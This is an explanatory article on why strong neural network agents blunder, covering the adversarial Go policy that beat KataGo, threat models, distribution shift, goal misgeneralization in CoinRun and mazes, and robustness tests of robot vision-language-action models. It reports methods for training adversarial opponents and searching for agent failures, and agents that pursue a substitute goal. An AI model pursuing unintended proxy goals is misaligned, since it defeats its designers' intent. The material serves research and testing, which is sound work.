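# Why capable neural network agents make blunders: distribution shift, adversarial inputs and human trust

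## Agents, distribution shift, adversarial inputs and blunders

Neural network agents are computer programs that learn how to act from practice or examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They play board games, steer cars, control robots and use web browsers on a person's behalf. The best match or beat skilled people on average, but some of these also make errors that a beginner would avoid. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters.

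The board game Go is a clear example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any person. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had become the first human to beat KataGo in an official game, though he needed a two-stone head start. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that he also won the deciding game of the match two days later.

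A 2022 version of KataGo lost almost every game to an opponent that novices can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained that opponent solely to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, goes through a typical game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% within nine moves. From move 74 the opponent slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed loop. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move that Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

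### Scoring an agent

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a trained neural network. The Go program KataGo also searches through possible continuations before it moves. Go programmers measure this search in visits, the number of positions the program examines per move.

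The remaining terms are easier to explain with a maze than with a Go board. In *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent has to reach a marked goal in a maze but sees only a window of 10 by 30 points around itself. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival and loses 0.001 with every step. The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, so an agent that arrives after 100 steps has a return of 0.9. If attempts are limited to 1,000 steps, an agent that never reaches the goal has a return of −1. One particular maze, with its walls, starting point and goal, is an environment setting.

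Write R(π, x) for the return that a policy π can expect in setting x, and let P be a probability distribution over settings, that is, a list of how likely each maze is to come up. Average-case performance is the expected return over settings drawn from P:

average case = E[R(π, x)], with x drawn at random from P

Worst-case performance is the lowest value over some allowed set X:

worst case = min R(π, x), over all x in X

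An agent that earns 0.9 in 999 of a thousand equally likely mazes and −1 in the last has a worst case of −1 but an average of 0.898. The one failure lowers the average by about as much as two extra steps in every maze would. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues point out in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* that researchers typically both train and evaluate agents on average performance. Such training puts hardly more pressure on the agent to fix the failure than to save two steps in every maze.

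One could instead aim at the worst case. The classical goal is to find the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable conditions in the set X. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) state it this way in *RobustRLlib*, a library of training methods for more reliable agents. The result depends heavily on which conditions X includes. If X contains a maze with no exit, every policy has the same worst case, so worst-case return cannot be used to tell a good agent from a bad one.

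### Shifts, adversaries and threat models

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. In the notation above, another distribution replaces P. If mazes like the bad one go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the agent's average drops from 0.898 to 0.71, even though its policy is the same. A shift can also introduce mazes that never came up in training, and the old scores are little help in predicting how the agent will do on those.

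An adversarial input is an input x that somebody has chosen to make a model fail, leaving P unchanged. When an opponent is trained to make one particular agent lose, researchers call the opponent an adversarial policy and the agent the victim. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists distributional shift and adversaries as separate problems, which seems right, since either can occur without the other. For example, the adversary in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) can choose only among settings from the agent's training distribution, so every failure it finds could in principle have turned up in an ordinary test.

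A setting bundles together several things that can vary:

- What the agent observes may change while the maze stays as it was, for instance through noise in a sensor or a smudge on a camera.
- The world may respond differently to the agent's actions, as when a floor becomes slippery or a motor lags behind its commands.
- The layout or the task may change, with a new wall or a goal in another corner.
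- If the agent shares its surroundings with another player, that player may change.

These are worth distinguishing because an agent that copes with noisy sensors may still fall over on a slippery floor. Chen and colleagues, who divide the possibilities more finely, tested 17 robust training methods across 273 configurations of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both kinds deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it helped. Because the changes can also interact, a training scheme described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) selects the environment and the other player as a pair.

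When KataGo lost, only its opponent was unusual. KataGo had a perfect view of the board, played under the rules it had trained on, and started from the usual empty board. But the opponent's moves steered play towards ring-shaped groups that are normally very rare. An adversary can therefore cause a distribution shift, which is one reason distribution shift and adversarial inputs so often overlap in practice.

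A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the victim, the actions open to the attacker, and whether the victim can adapt. Without one, a report that an adversary has beaten an agent means little. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary player who tries to win by placing stones or passing. The attacker has gray-box access, meaning that they can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot inspect the network's weights. White-box access would also let them inspect the weights, while black-box access would let them neither query the network this way nor inspect its weights. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout, as it does when a company releases a model and doesn't update it.

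These restrictions make the result interesting. Wang and colleagues contrast their attack with one that another team developed at about the same time, which added two extra moves to the board before having KataGo continue. They point out that an attacker who can force an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. They also track how much computation the attacker uses. Otherwise the simplest attack would be to train KataGo for longer than its developers had and play the improved program against the old one, which would reveal no particular weakness.

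### The arithmetic of rare failures

If an agent fails in a share p of settings, and testers try it on n settings drawn independently from P, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent fails in 1 of 1,000 settings, 1,000 random tests will find no failures about 37% of the time. If it fails in 1 of 100,000, they will find none about 99% of the time. Yet if people then use the agent a million times a day, in settings that follow the same distribution, it will fail about ten times a day.

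These figures follow a general rule. Uesato and colleagues note that when the probability p of failure on each test is small, the chance of finding no failures in c/p tests is close to e^(−c). After 1/p tests, that chance is still about 37%, and it takes about 3/p tests to bring it down to 5%. In their example, a car maker decides that one crash through the car's own fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is then worth selling only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and the maker would have to drive it at least that far to be reasonably confident that it does. Even so, a car right at the threshold would have a 37% chance of completing those miles without a crash.

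Average scores take far fewer tests to measure, which can give a false impression of how much a test has established. When every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 600 tests are enough for 95% confidence that the true average loss is at most 0.05 above the measured one. But the number of tests in this bound grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so if a single failure can produce a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, the same assurance requires around 600 million tests.

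All of this assumes that the settings are chosen at random. Uesato and colleagues show that an attacker who knew how likely the agent was to fail in each setting would do best to use the worst one every time. If the agent always fails in one maze out of 100,000, an attacker who knows which one can make it fail every time by choosing that maze.

How much an attacker gains by choosing the maze depends on how the failures are spread across mazes, so it can't be calculated from p alone. If an agent fails at random once in every 1,000 attempts, whatever the maze, the attacker gains nothing. An agent that always fails in one maze out of 1,000 and never in the others would have the same failure rate in random tests, but an attacker who chose that maze could raise the rate from 0.1% to 100%.

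### Blunders and three measures of robustness

A blunder is a serious error that a competent human would easily avoid or recognise. A low return alone does not show that an agent has blundered, since every agent does badly in a maze with no exit, and losing at Go to a much stronger player is not foolish. Because the definition depends on a comparison with a person, a precise version must specify which person and what that person is assumed to know.

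In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call an agent human robust if it cannot be made to commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. Formally, they imagine an all-knowing observer who follows the agent and can at any point ask a human to make some decisions in its place. The human has "ordinary skill in the art", a phrase from patent law for someone with normal knowledge of a field who is not a genius. The agent is not human robust in that environment if there is any point at which this human, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the agent.

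Most of the definition's odd-looking clauses block a particular objection. The observer picks the moment because an ordinary player can't reasonably be expected to predict where a far stronger program will go wrong. Hindsight is not allowed because a person who had already seen the disaster would know too much. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses. "Intentionally" deals with Go beginners, some of whom rush to capture stones that the opponent could not have saved anyway. This habit wastes moves but occasionally spoils a trap, and they would drop it as they improved. The definition also applies to one environment at a time. Otherwise no program could ever pass, because one could imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human at the board.

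KataGo's loss clearly fails this test. The observer could have stopped the game before move 189 and called in an amateur. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can defend against such attacks virtually 100% of the time, in the ring-shaped cases by capturing the opponent's stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. Pelrine said in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* that a human would find the trap "quite easy to spot".

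Human robustness is a demanding standard because an agent fails it with even one bad point, however rarely the agent gets there. It also doesn't measure how hard an attacker must work to reach that point. Tseng and colleagues therefore add two measures defined without reference to humans.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats the agent in a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent does. It can be expressed as a fraction of the agent's own training computation. If the opponent has to win only half its games, this fraction cannot exceed one, because a second copy of the agent would win that often. Experiments can establish only an upper limit, because someone may always find an attack that takes less computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the opponent that beat the 2022 version of KataGo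 in 97% of games took about 10% of KataGo's training computation, so KataGo's robustness at that win rate was at most about a tenth.

Inference-compute robustness, presented as the more speculative idea, is the rate at which an agent's results against an opponent improve as the agent gets more time to think during play, which in Go means more visits. This rate can be compared with the agent's rate of improvement against a copy of itself whose computation stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the agent is poor at correcting its own mistakes.

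The measures sometimes conflict. Tseng and colleagues used little compute to train some opponents that drew the victim into moves no amateur would make, but these opponents were much less effective when the victim searched further. Such an opponent may not worry someone who runs a Go program with plenty of compute, but it probably should worry someone who wants to know whether the program understands the position.

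### Where the views part

Some researchers think failures like KataGo's show that an agent has learned something other than the task, and that a small change in its surroundings is enough to expose this. Others emphasize testing, because average scores hide failures that people find only by looking for them. Work on adversarial opponents also supports the claim that even very great average strength does not remove such weak points. More optimistic researchers expect broader training and more computation to get rid of most blunders. Another view is that observers are part of the explanation, because they assume that whatever is easy for people must be easy for a machine.

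These views are partly compatible, and they disagree most clearly about what happens next. The optimists have a strong case if a defence against known failures also stops new ones. If it does not, there is still the question of whether failures that only a determined adversary can produce matter much to ordinary users. People who see an agent blunder also have to decide how far to trust it afterwards. This raises a factual question about how they react and a harder one about how they should.

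## The view that small changes expose agents that never learned the task

Suppose an agent trains only in mazes where the goal lies in the upper right corner. A policy that heads for the goal and one that heads for the corner then earn the same return in every training maze. Training changes the policy only in response to returns, so it doesn't favour either one, and which the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. The two policies behave differently only when the goal is somewhere else, so training scores can't show which one the agent has learned.

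Many researchers think capable agents make a large share of their blunders because they never learned the intended task. In their view, a high score proves only that an agent has found a rule that works in the training settings. That rule may be a shortcut, based on a feature that happened to accompany success in training, and a change that a person would consider irrelevant can then make it fail. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Schema Networks* that people have no trouble applying their experience of a video game to altered versions, whereas models based on deep networks "are easily fooled".

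Researchers can test this view by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, keeping the policy fixed, and checking whether the score drops. The result is informative only if the agent was good at the original task and the altered task is no harder. The early experiments did not always establish both conditions.

### Early evidence from games and mazes

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks and scores by breaking them. Kansky and colleagues trained agents on the standard game with A3C, then a leading method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). They tested the agents on four altered versions without further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. A third had a single group of bricks that reappeared in a random place after each hit. The fourth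 had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

The A3C agents averaged 0.60 points per game with the raised paddle, 9.55 with the wall, 6.83 with the moving target and −39.35 when juggling. The team's own method, Schema Networks, learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans with them. After training only on a miniature Breakout, it scored 41.42, 35.22, 21.38 and −0.11 on the same versions.

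The paddle result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kansky and colleagues did not report the A3C agents' scores on standard Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown. The agents had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at the Atari's 60 frames per second, and may never have played well. Their scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points around the average of 0.60. Schema Networks received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen, and when A3C received similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.10.

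Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss, because both methods trained until they stopped improving. The agent gained a point for bricks of six colours and lost a point for bricks of two others. During training, the bad bricks appeared in random places. For the test, the team put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned which colours earn points should aim for the good side. A3C averaged −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with the object information, compared with 5.77 for Schema Networks, though the spreads overlap.

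*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of test to many Atari games and addresses the objection that an altered game may be harder. Most of its changes simplify or recolour the game, so a reliable agent should do at least as well as before. The agents had trained only on the original games, and people played some of the altered ones for comparison. The paper concludes that the agents fall far short of human intelligence.

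An agent can also fail when nobody has altered the task. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built grid mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. Agents trained on ten mazes got the highest possible score, 2.1, on those mazes but −0.1 on new mazes from the same generator. The gap closed when agents trained on 10,000 mazes. The agents trained on ten had overfitted, meaning they had learned those particular mazes instead of the pattern behind them.

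Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent can memorise by randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. An object's appearance then did not predict its value, so there was no general rule to learn. The agents still scored 2.0 on a thousand such mazes, but about −0.1 on new ones. A common safeguard at the time was to add randomness to the game during testing, for example by making it repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This did not expose the memorisation, because the agents' scores remained high as long as they stayed in their training mazes.

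The same study shows that the choice of network can determine which rule an agent learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of an image, and a plain fully connected network both scored 2.1 when trained on a thousand ordinary mazes. On new mazes, the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the fully connected network scored 1.6. An object's value did not depend on its position, which a network that treats all parts of the image alike can learn more easily.

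Zhang and colleagues add that people overfit too. Someone who gets on a bicycle with reversed steering may need months to relearn how to ride. But people can usually notice that a habit has stopped working, while the agents in these experiments could not adjust because their policies stayed fixed.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested whether agents learned to remember a maze's layout, a skill that the reward was supposed to encourage. The agent saw the maze from the inside and earned 10 points each time it reached a goal, after which the game moved it back to a starting point in the same maze. It had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as possible. An agent that remembers the layout should return to the goal faster than it first found it. Agents generally did so when the training and test maps were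 the same, but after training on 1,000 maps, they showed no sign of doing so on 100 new ones.

The team also tested these agents on two simple maps, each with only two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time on one map and 42.6% on the other, which is no better than chance. The second figure has a margin of 35 points, so it is weak evidence by itself. The agents still earned rewards on new maps. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned a way of exploring that works tolerably in most mazes and requires no memory of the map.

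### The coin at the end of the level

Dhiman's agents had learned something that carried over to new maps, but not the skill the researchers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalized a related distinction between capability failures, where an agent does nothing sensible in a new setting, and goal misgeneralization, where it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

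Langosco and colleagues test whether a network has goals by comparing two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes in the new setting. One is a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, which gives the path probability p_agt(τ). The other is a mixture of policies that map observations to actions without any aim, which gives it probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent's return is low but p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that were random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for the video games below the team watched the agents' behaviour to judge whether they were pursuing goals.

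The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels, which varied too much for a memorised sequence of moves to help much. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

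The agent might have been looking for the wall rather than following the rule "run to the end", so the team made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. A second part of the network, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

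A little variety in training fixed much of this. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents missed it far less often, and more random placement helped further. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin picked it up more often than an agent blind to coins would by accident, so they had not ignored it entirely. Variety helped less in a similar experiment with mazes, where the agent was trained to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

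An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't match the real one perfectly. In another of their mazes, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

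These results count against the strongest version of the view. An agent that can cross thousands of unfamiliar levels has learned most of what CoinRun requires. It hasn't learned that the goal is the coin rather than the end of the level, because the training levels didn't distinguish the two. The 2% result suggests that the network could have learned the intended rule.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers cared about lines, this is misgeneralization, but nothing in its training indicated that shape mattered more than colour. The result might suggest that such agents favour colour over shape.

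Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes to check this. They first noticed a flaw in the original set-up. Shrinking the image to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and which mazes it trains on. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

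When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents chose the line. This happens because an image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. To an agent that finds its target through the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while a red line on a black background is invisible. The reverse is true for an agent that uses the red grid. Either grid works in training, and the random seed seems to determine which one an agent uses.

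This explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, less than the two researchers had expected. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly competent yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed it. Testing one agent therefore provides only limited evidence about how another will behave, even if the training procedure is identical.

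### Robots that see, read and act

All of these agents were small networks trained on a single game. Vision-language-action models start from broad training on images, text and robot recordings, which might reduce the problem. They take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and output the movements of a robot arm. Several succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

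*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models while changing one of seven things at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four models that do very well on the unaltered tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position, distance or angle | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
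| Starting pose of the robot arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Textures of the background and table | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Blur and other image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose did the most damage, taking some models from above 90% to below 30%. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, and some are, but others double the camera's distance from the scene or swing it far around the table. A person steering the arm through that camera would probably still find the soup, but they would notice the larger changes. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a good deal, because its close-up view of the gripper stays much the same when the main camera moves.

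The tests that changed the object layout are more revealing. Several models performed almost as well when the team added stray objects to the table, so clutter was not their main problem. Their performance fell much more when the team moved the object they were supposed to pick up. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where that object usually is.

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss of the seven, about 25 points, and for OpenVLA-OFT the loss was under 16. To check whether the model understood the paraphrases, the team gave it no instruction at all. Its success rate barely changed on the set of tasks that vary the object, and dropped significantly only on long, multi-step tasks. Then they changed the goal, asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot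 tended to carry on with the original task. If a scene always came with the same request in training, the model could work out what to do from the picture alone.

This failure resembles the one in CoinRun, except that the model defaults to a familiar request instead of the end of the level. Still, the claim that such models ignore language completely is too strong. OpenVLA-OFT needed the words for long tasks, and an older model, OpenVLA, dropped from 76.5% to 26.8% when the wording changed, which could not happen if the words had no effect.

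*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies and adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as the target moving, an obstacle blocking the arm's path, or the camera failing. It has 22 kinds of change made before a task starts and 20 made during it. Reviewers checked each altered task in six rounds to make sure it still made sense and was physically possible for a robot. The policies succeeded on 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts at the unaltered tasks. Changes made before the task lowered each policy's average success rate by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during it lowered the average by 16.7 to 32.5.

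The policies that scored highest on the unaltered tasks were not always the best at handling changes. A policy called FastWAM beat another, π0.5, by 97.8% to 93.3% on the unaltered tasks, but lost to it by 70.1% to 73.8% when things changed midway. A policy that handles a change made before the task starts also does not necessarily handle the same change during the task, or vice versa. LingBot-VA, the best policy under changes during the task, succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera had moved before the start and 60.8% when it moved partway through. When the object's destination moved instead, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came before the start and 29.2% if it came during the task.

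Five policies that scored at least 69.6% under each of four changes alone scored only 9.2% to 12.9% under certain combinations of two or three. These low scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark has only eight tasks. A policy that always solved one task and never solved the other seven would score 12.5%, and all five policies scored close to that. The combinations may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for this whole family of policies while having little effect on one.

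*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that policies reached for an object that was no longer there, and followed almost the same path when the instruction was gibberish. The paper notes that such behaviour does not prove memorisation, and another of its experiments supports that caution. Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested. A policy that had only memorised a sequence of movements should not gain so much from waiting, so some of these failures probably come more from acting at a bad moment than from not knowing the task.

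### What a light repair can recover

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct reply to this view. The paper divides a vision-language-action model into a visual encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers called features, and the rest, which combines these features with the instruction and chooses movements. Moving the camera changes the image but not the task. So the part that chooses movements may be sound and fail only because the encoder gives it features unlike any it received in training.

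If that is right, a small correction to the features should be enough. For each visual feature F, the simpler of their two methods learns one number γ that rescales it and one number β that shifts it:

corrected feature = (1 + γ) × F + β

The method applies the same correction to every image and keeps the rest of the model frozen. With 2,048 features, the correction has 4,096 adjustable numbers, in a model with billions. The method learns them from a single human demonstration of each task, filmed from the new position. On LIBERO tasks with unfamiliar camera positions, it raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A second method, which adjusts 4.7 million numbers inside the encoder, reached 90.8%.

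This is hard to reconcile with the claim that π0.5 had never learned the tasks. Four thousand numbers, applied the same way to every image, can't hold much knowledge of how to open a drawer or stack bowls, so most of that skill must have been in the model already. The amount of repair an agent needs helps show whether it had learned a task. If a tiny correction restores its performance, the agent probably had the skill but could not apply it.

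The case for blaming the encoder in particular is weaker. Li and colleagues also reached 90.3% by adjusting the model as a whole, with 467 million numbers and the same demonstrations. Correcting the encoder is sufficient, but that doesn't show that the fault must lie there. Their mathematical argument that small corrections can restore the original behaviour depends on the assumption that the whole loss comes from changes in the visual features.

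The repair also requires somebody to notice that the camera has moved and to demonstrate each task again. It is doubtful so far that preparing a model in advance can avoid this. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports an attempt with the same base model, π0.5, trained on ten recordings for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change, and tested on different tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with an altered camera. The two studies used different camera changes and training recipes, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that the easy repair depends on demonstrations of the exact task from the exact camera angle.

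Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied conditions. On their own benchmark, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, a version trained on this data averaged 59.2% under changes made before a task, against 59.3% for a version without the extra training.

The reply is therefore strongest for failures caused by moving the camera, which look the most dramatic in the table. Li and colleagues tested only visual changes: camera position, lighting, textures and image noise. Without any repair, π0.5 already scored above 93% on the last three. They did not test altered starting poses, where even the 20,000 recordings helped little, or requests for a different object in a familiar scene. A robot that fetches the soup when someone asks for the tomato sauce can see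 the scene well enough, so correcting its vision would not make it follow the request.

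## The view that average scores hide failures that must be searched for

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected their agents were running to the end of the level. Fei and colleagues listed seven things to change around a robot arm. Tests like these reveal only the weaknesses somebody thought to look for. Random tests don't depend on anyone's suspicions, but they almost never find a rare failure.

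In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, including Avraham Ruderman, Jonathan Uesato and Pushmeet Kohli, proposed that testers use an algorithm to search for failures. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a single failure can do great harm, the tester should act as an adversary and pick the settings in which the agent is most likely to fail. The paper recommends this even when nobody wants to harm the agent, since many failures arise without an attacker.

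This view allows that an agent may have learned its task in almost every situation and still fail in a few.

An average can also hide what kind of failure occurred. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids that each held one goal and one square of lava. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, entering the lava lost 1 point, and running out of time earned nothing. An agent that solves 90 grids out of 100 and runs out of time in the rest averages 0.9, and so does an agent that solves 95 and walks into the lava in the other five. Kenton and colleagues therefore counted lava deaths separately, and found that standard agents still walked into the lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others.

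### A search over mazes

Ruderman and colleagues studied agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level average scores on this task. Ruderman and colleagues optimised the mazes' structure to make the agent do badly, instead of drawing more mazes at random.

Kohli and colleagues describe the search as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. Such a method proposes some mazes, runs the agent in them, and uses only the returns to decide which mazes to try next. It needs no formula for how the return depends on the walls, which is convenient because a wall is either there or not.

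The search turned up mazes in which the agents never found the goal, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Complicated layouts don't seem to explain the failures, because Kohli and colleagues report that the agents kept failing after the team removed many of the walls, which left mazes simpler than the ones the search began with. A person would presumably find these mazes easier, so the failures look like blunders.

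The search shows that such mazes exist, but Kohli and colleagues say that random sampling almost never produces a maze with a high failure probability. It is therefore unclear how much these mazes matter to someone who will only use the agent in ordinary ones.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that when one agent failed in a maze, other agents failed in it too, including agents with significantly different network architectures. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the agents had in common, such as the mazes they trained on, than a quirk in one network's weights. If the generator seldom produced open mazes, for example, every agent would have had little practice with them.

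The results in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) point the same way for a different kind of maze-solver, a network that is given a whole maze and must mark the shortest path through it. Six runs, from three random seeds under each of two settings, produced only 36 failures in 6,000 attempts. Yet one maze got a wrong answer in four of the six runs, and three others did in three runs each. At that failure rate, so much overlap would be very unlikely if each network failed at random. The errors were mild, however, since 22 of the 33 wrong answers were paths two steps too long and only one did not reach the goal.

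### Learning from an agent's weaker past

If an agent takes unusually long in one maze, similar mazes may be worth trying in a search for failures. A tester who records only whether a walking robot fell has no such clue, because an episode in which the robot nearly toppled counts the same as one in which it never wobbled.

Uesato and colleagues studied this harder case in two simulators. In the first, a car drives round a track whose shape is described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In the second, a humanoid body starts in a standing pose and has to stay upright, failing if its head drops below 70 centimetres. The team took the starting poses from the movements of another trained agent and left out its attempts that ended in a fall, so that it was possible to stay up from every pose.

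The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, or complete attempts. A tester would need to run more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training included. Training a network to recognise dangerous poses would take far more episodes, because it would require many falls.

Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, and training had already produced a record of when they fell. Uesato and colleagues used this record to train a second network, the failure predictor. It estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition, the agent's stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions at the time (trainers add noise so that an agent tries new things). The team discarded data from the beginning of training, when agents fail at almost everything. To test the finished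 agent, they set the training stage and noise level to match it and ran the predictor on new starting conditions.

This works if old and new versions of the agent fail under the same starting conditions. Suppose an earlier agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, but in the same proportions across starting conditions. The predictor then gets examples of failure 100 times faster. It may badly misjudge how often the final agent fails overall, since it has seen few of that agent's failures. This doesn't hinder the search for failures, which depends only on how the predictor ranks the starting conditions.

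To search for failures, the tester draws a large batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid, and uses the predictor to rate the risk of each. This takes very little computation compared with running the agent. The tester then runs the agent only on the condition with the highest predicted risk. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch and repeats the process. Drawing fresh batches, instead of repeating one condition, gives some protection against the predictor's errors.

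Uesato and colleagues tried this on five separately trained agents in each simulator. For the car, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash, and the predictor-guided search took 5. The median reduction was a factor of 198. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 episodes and 33, with a reduction by a factor of about 3,100. The gains in computing time were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, making it about 61 times faster overall.

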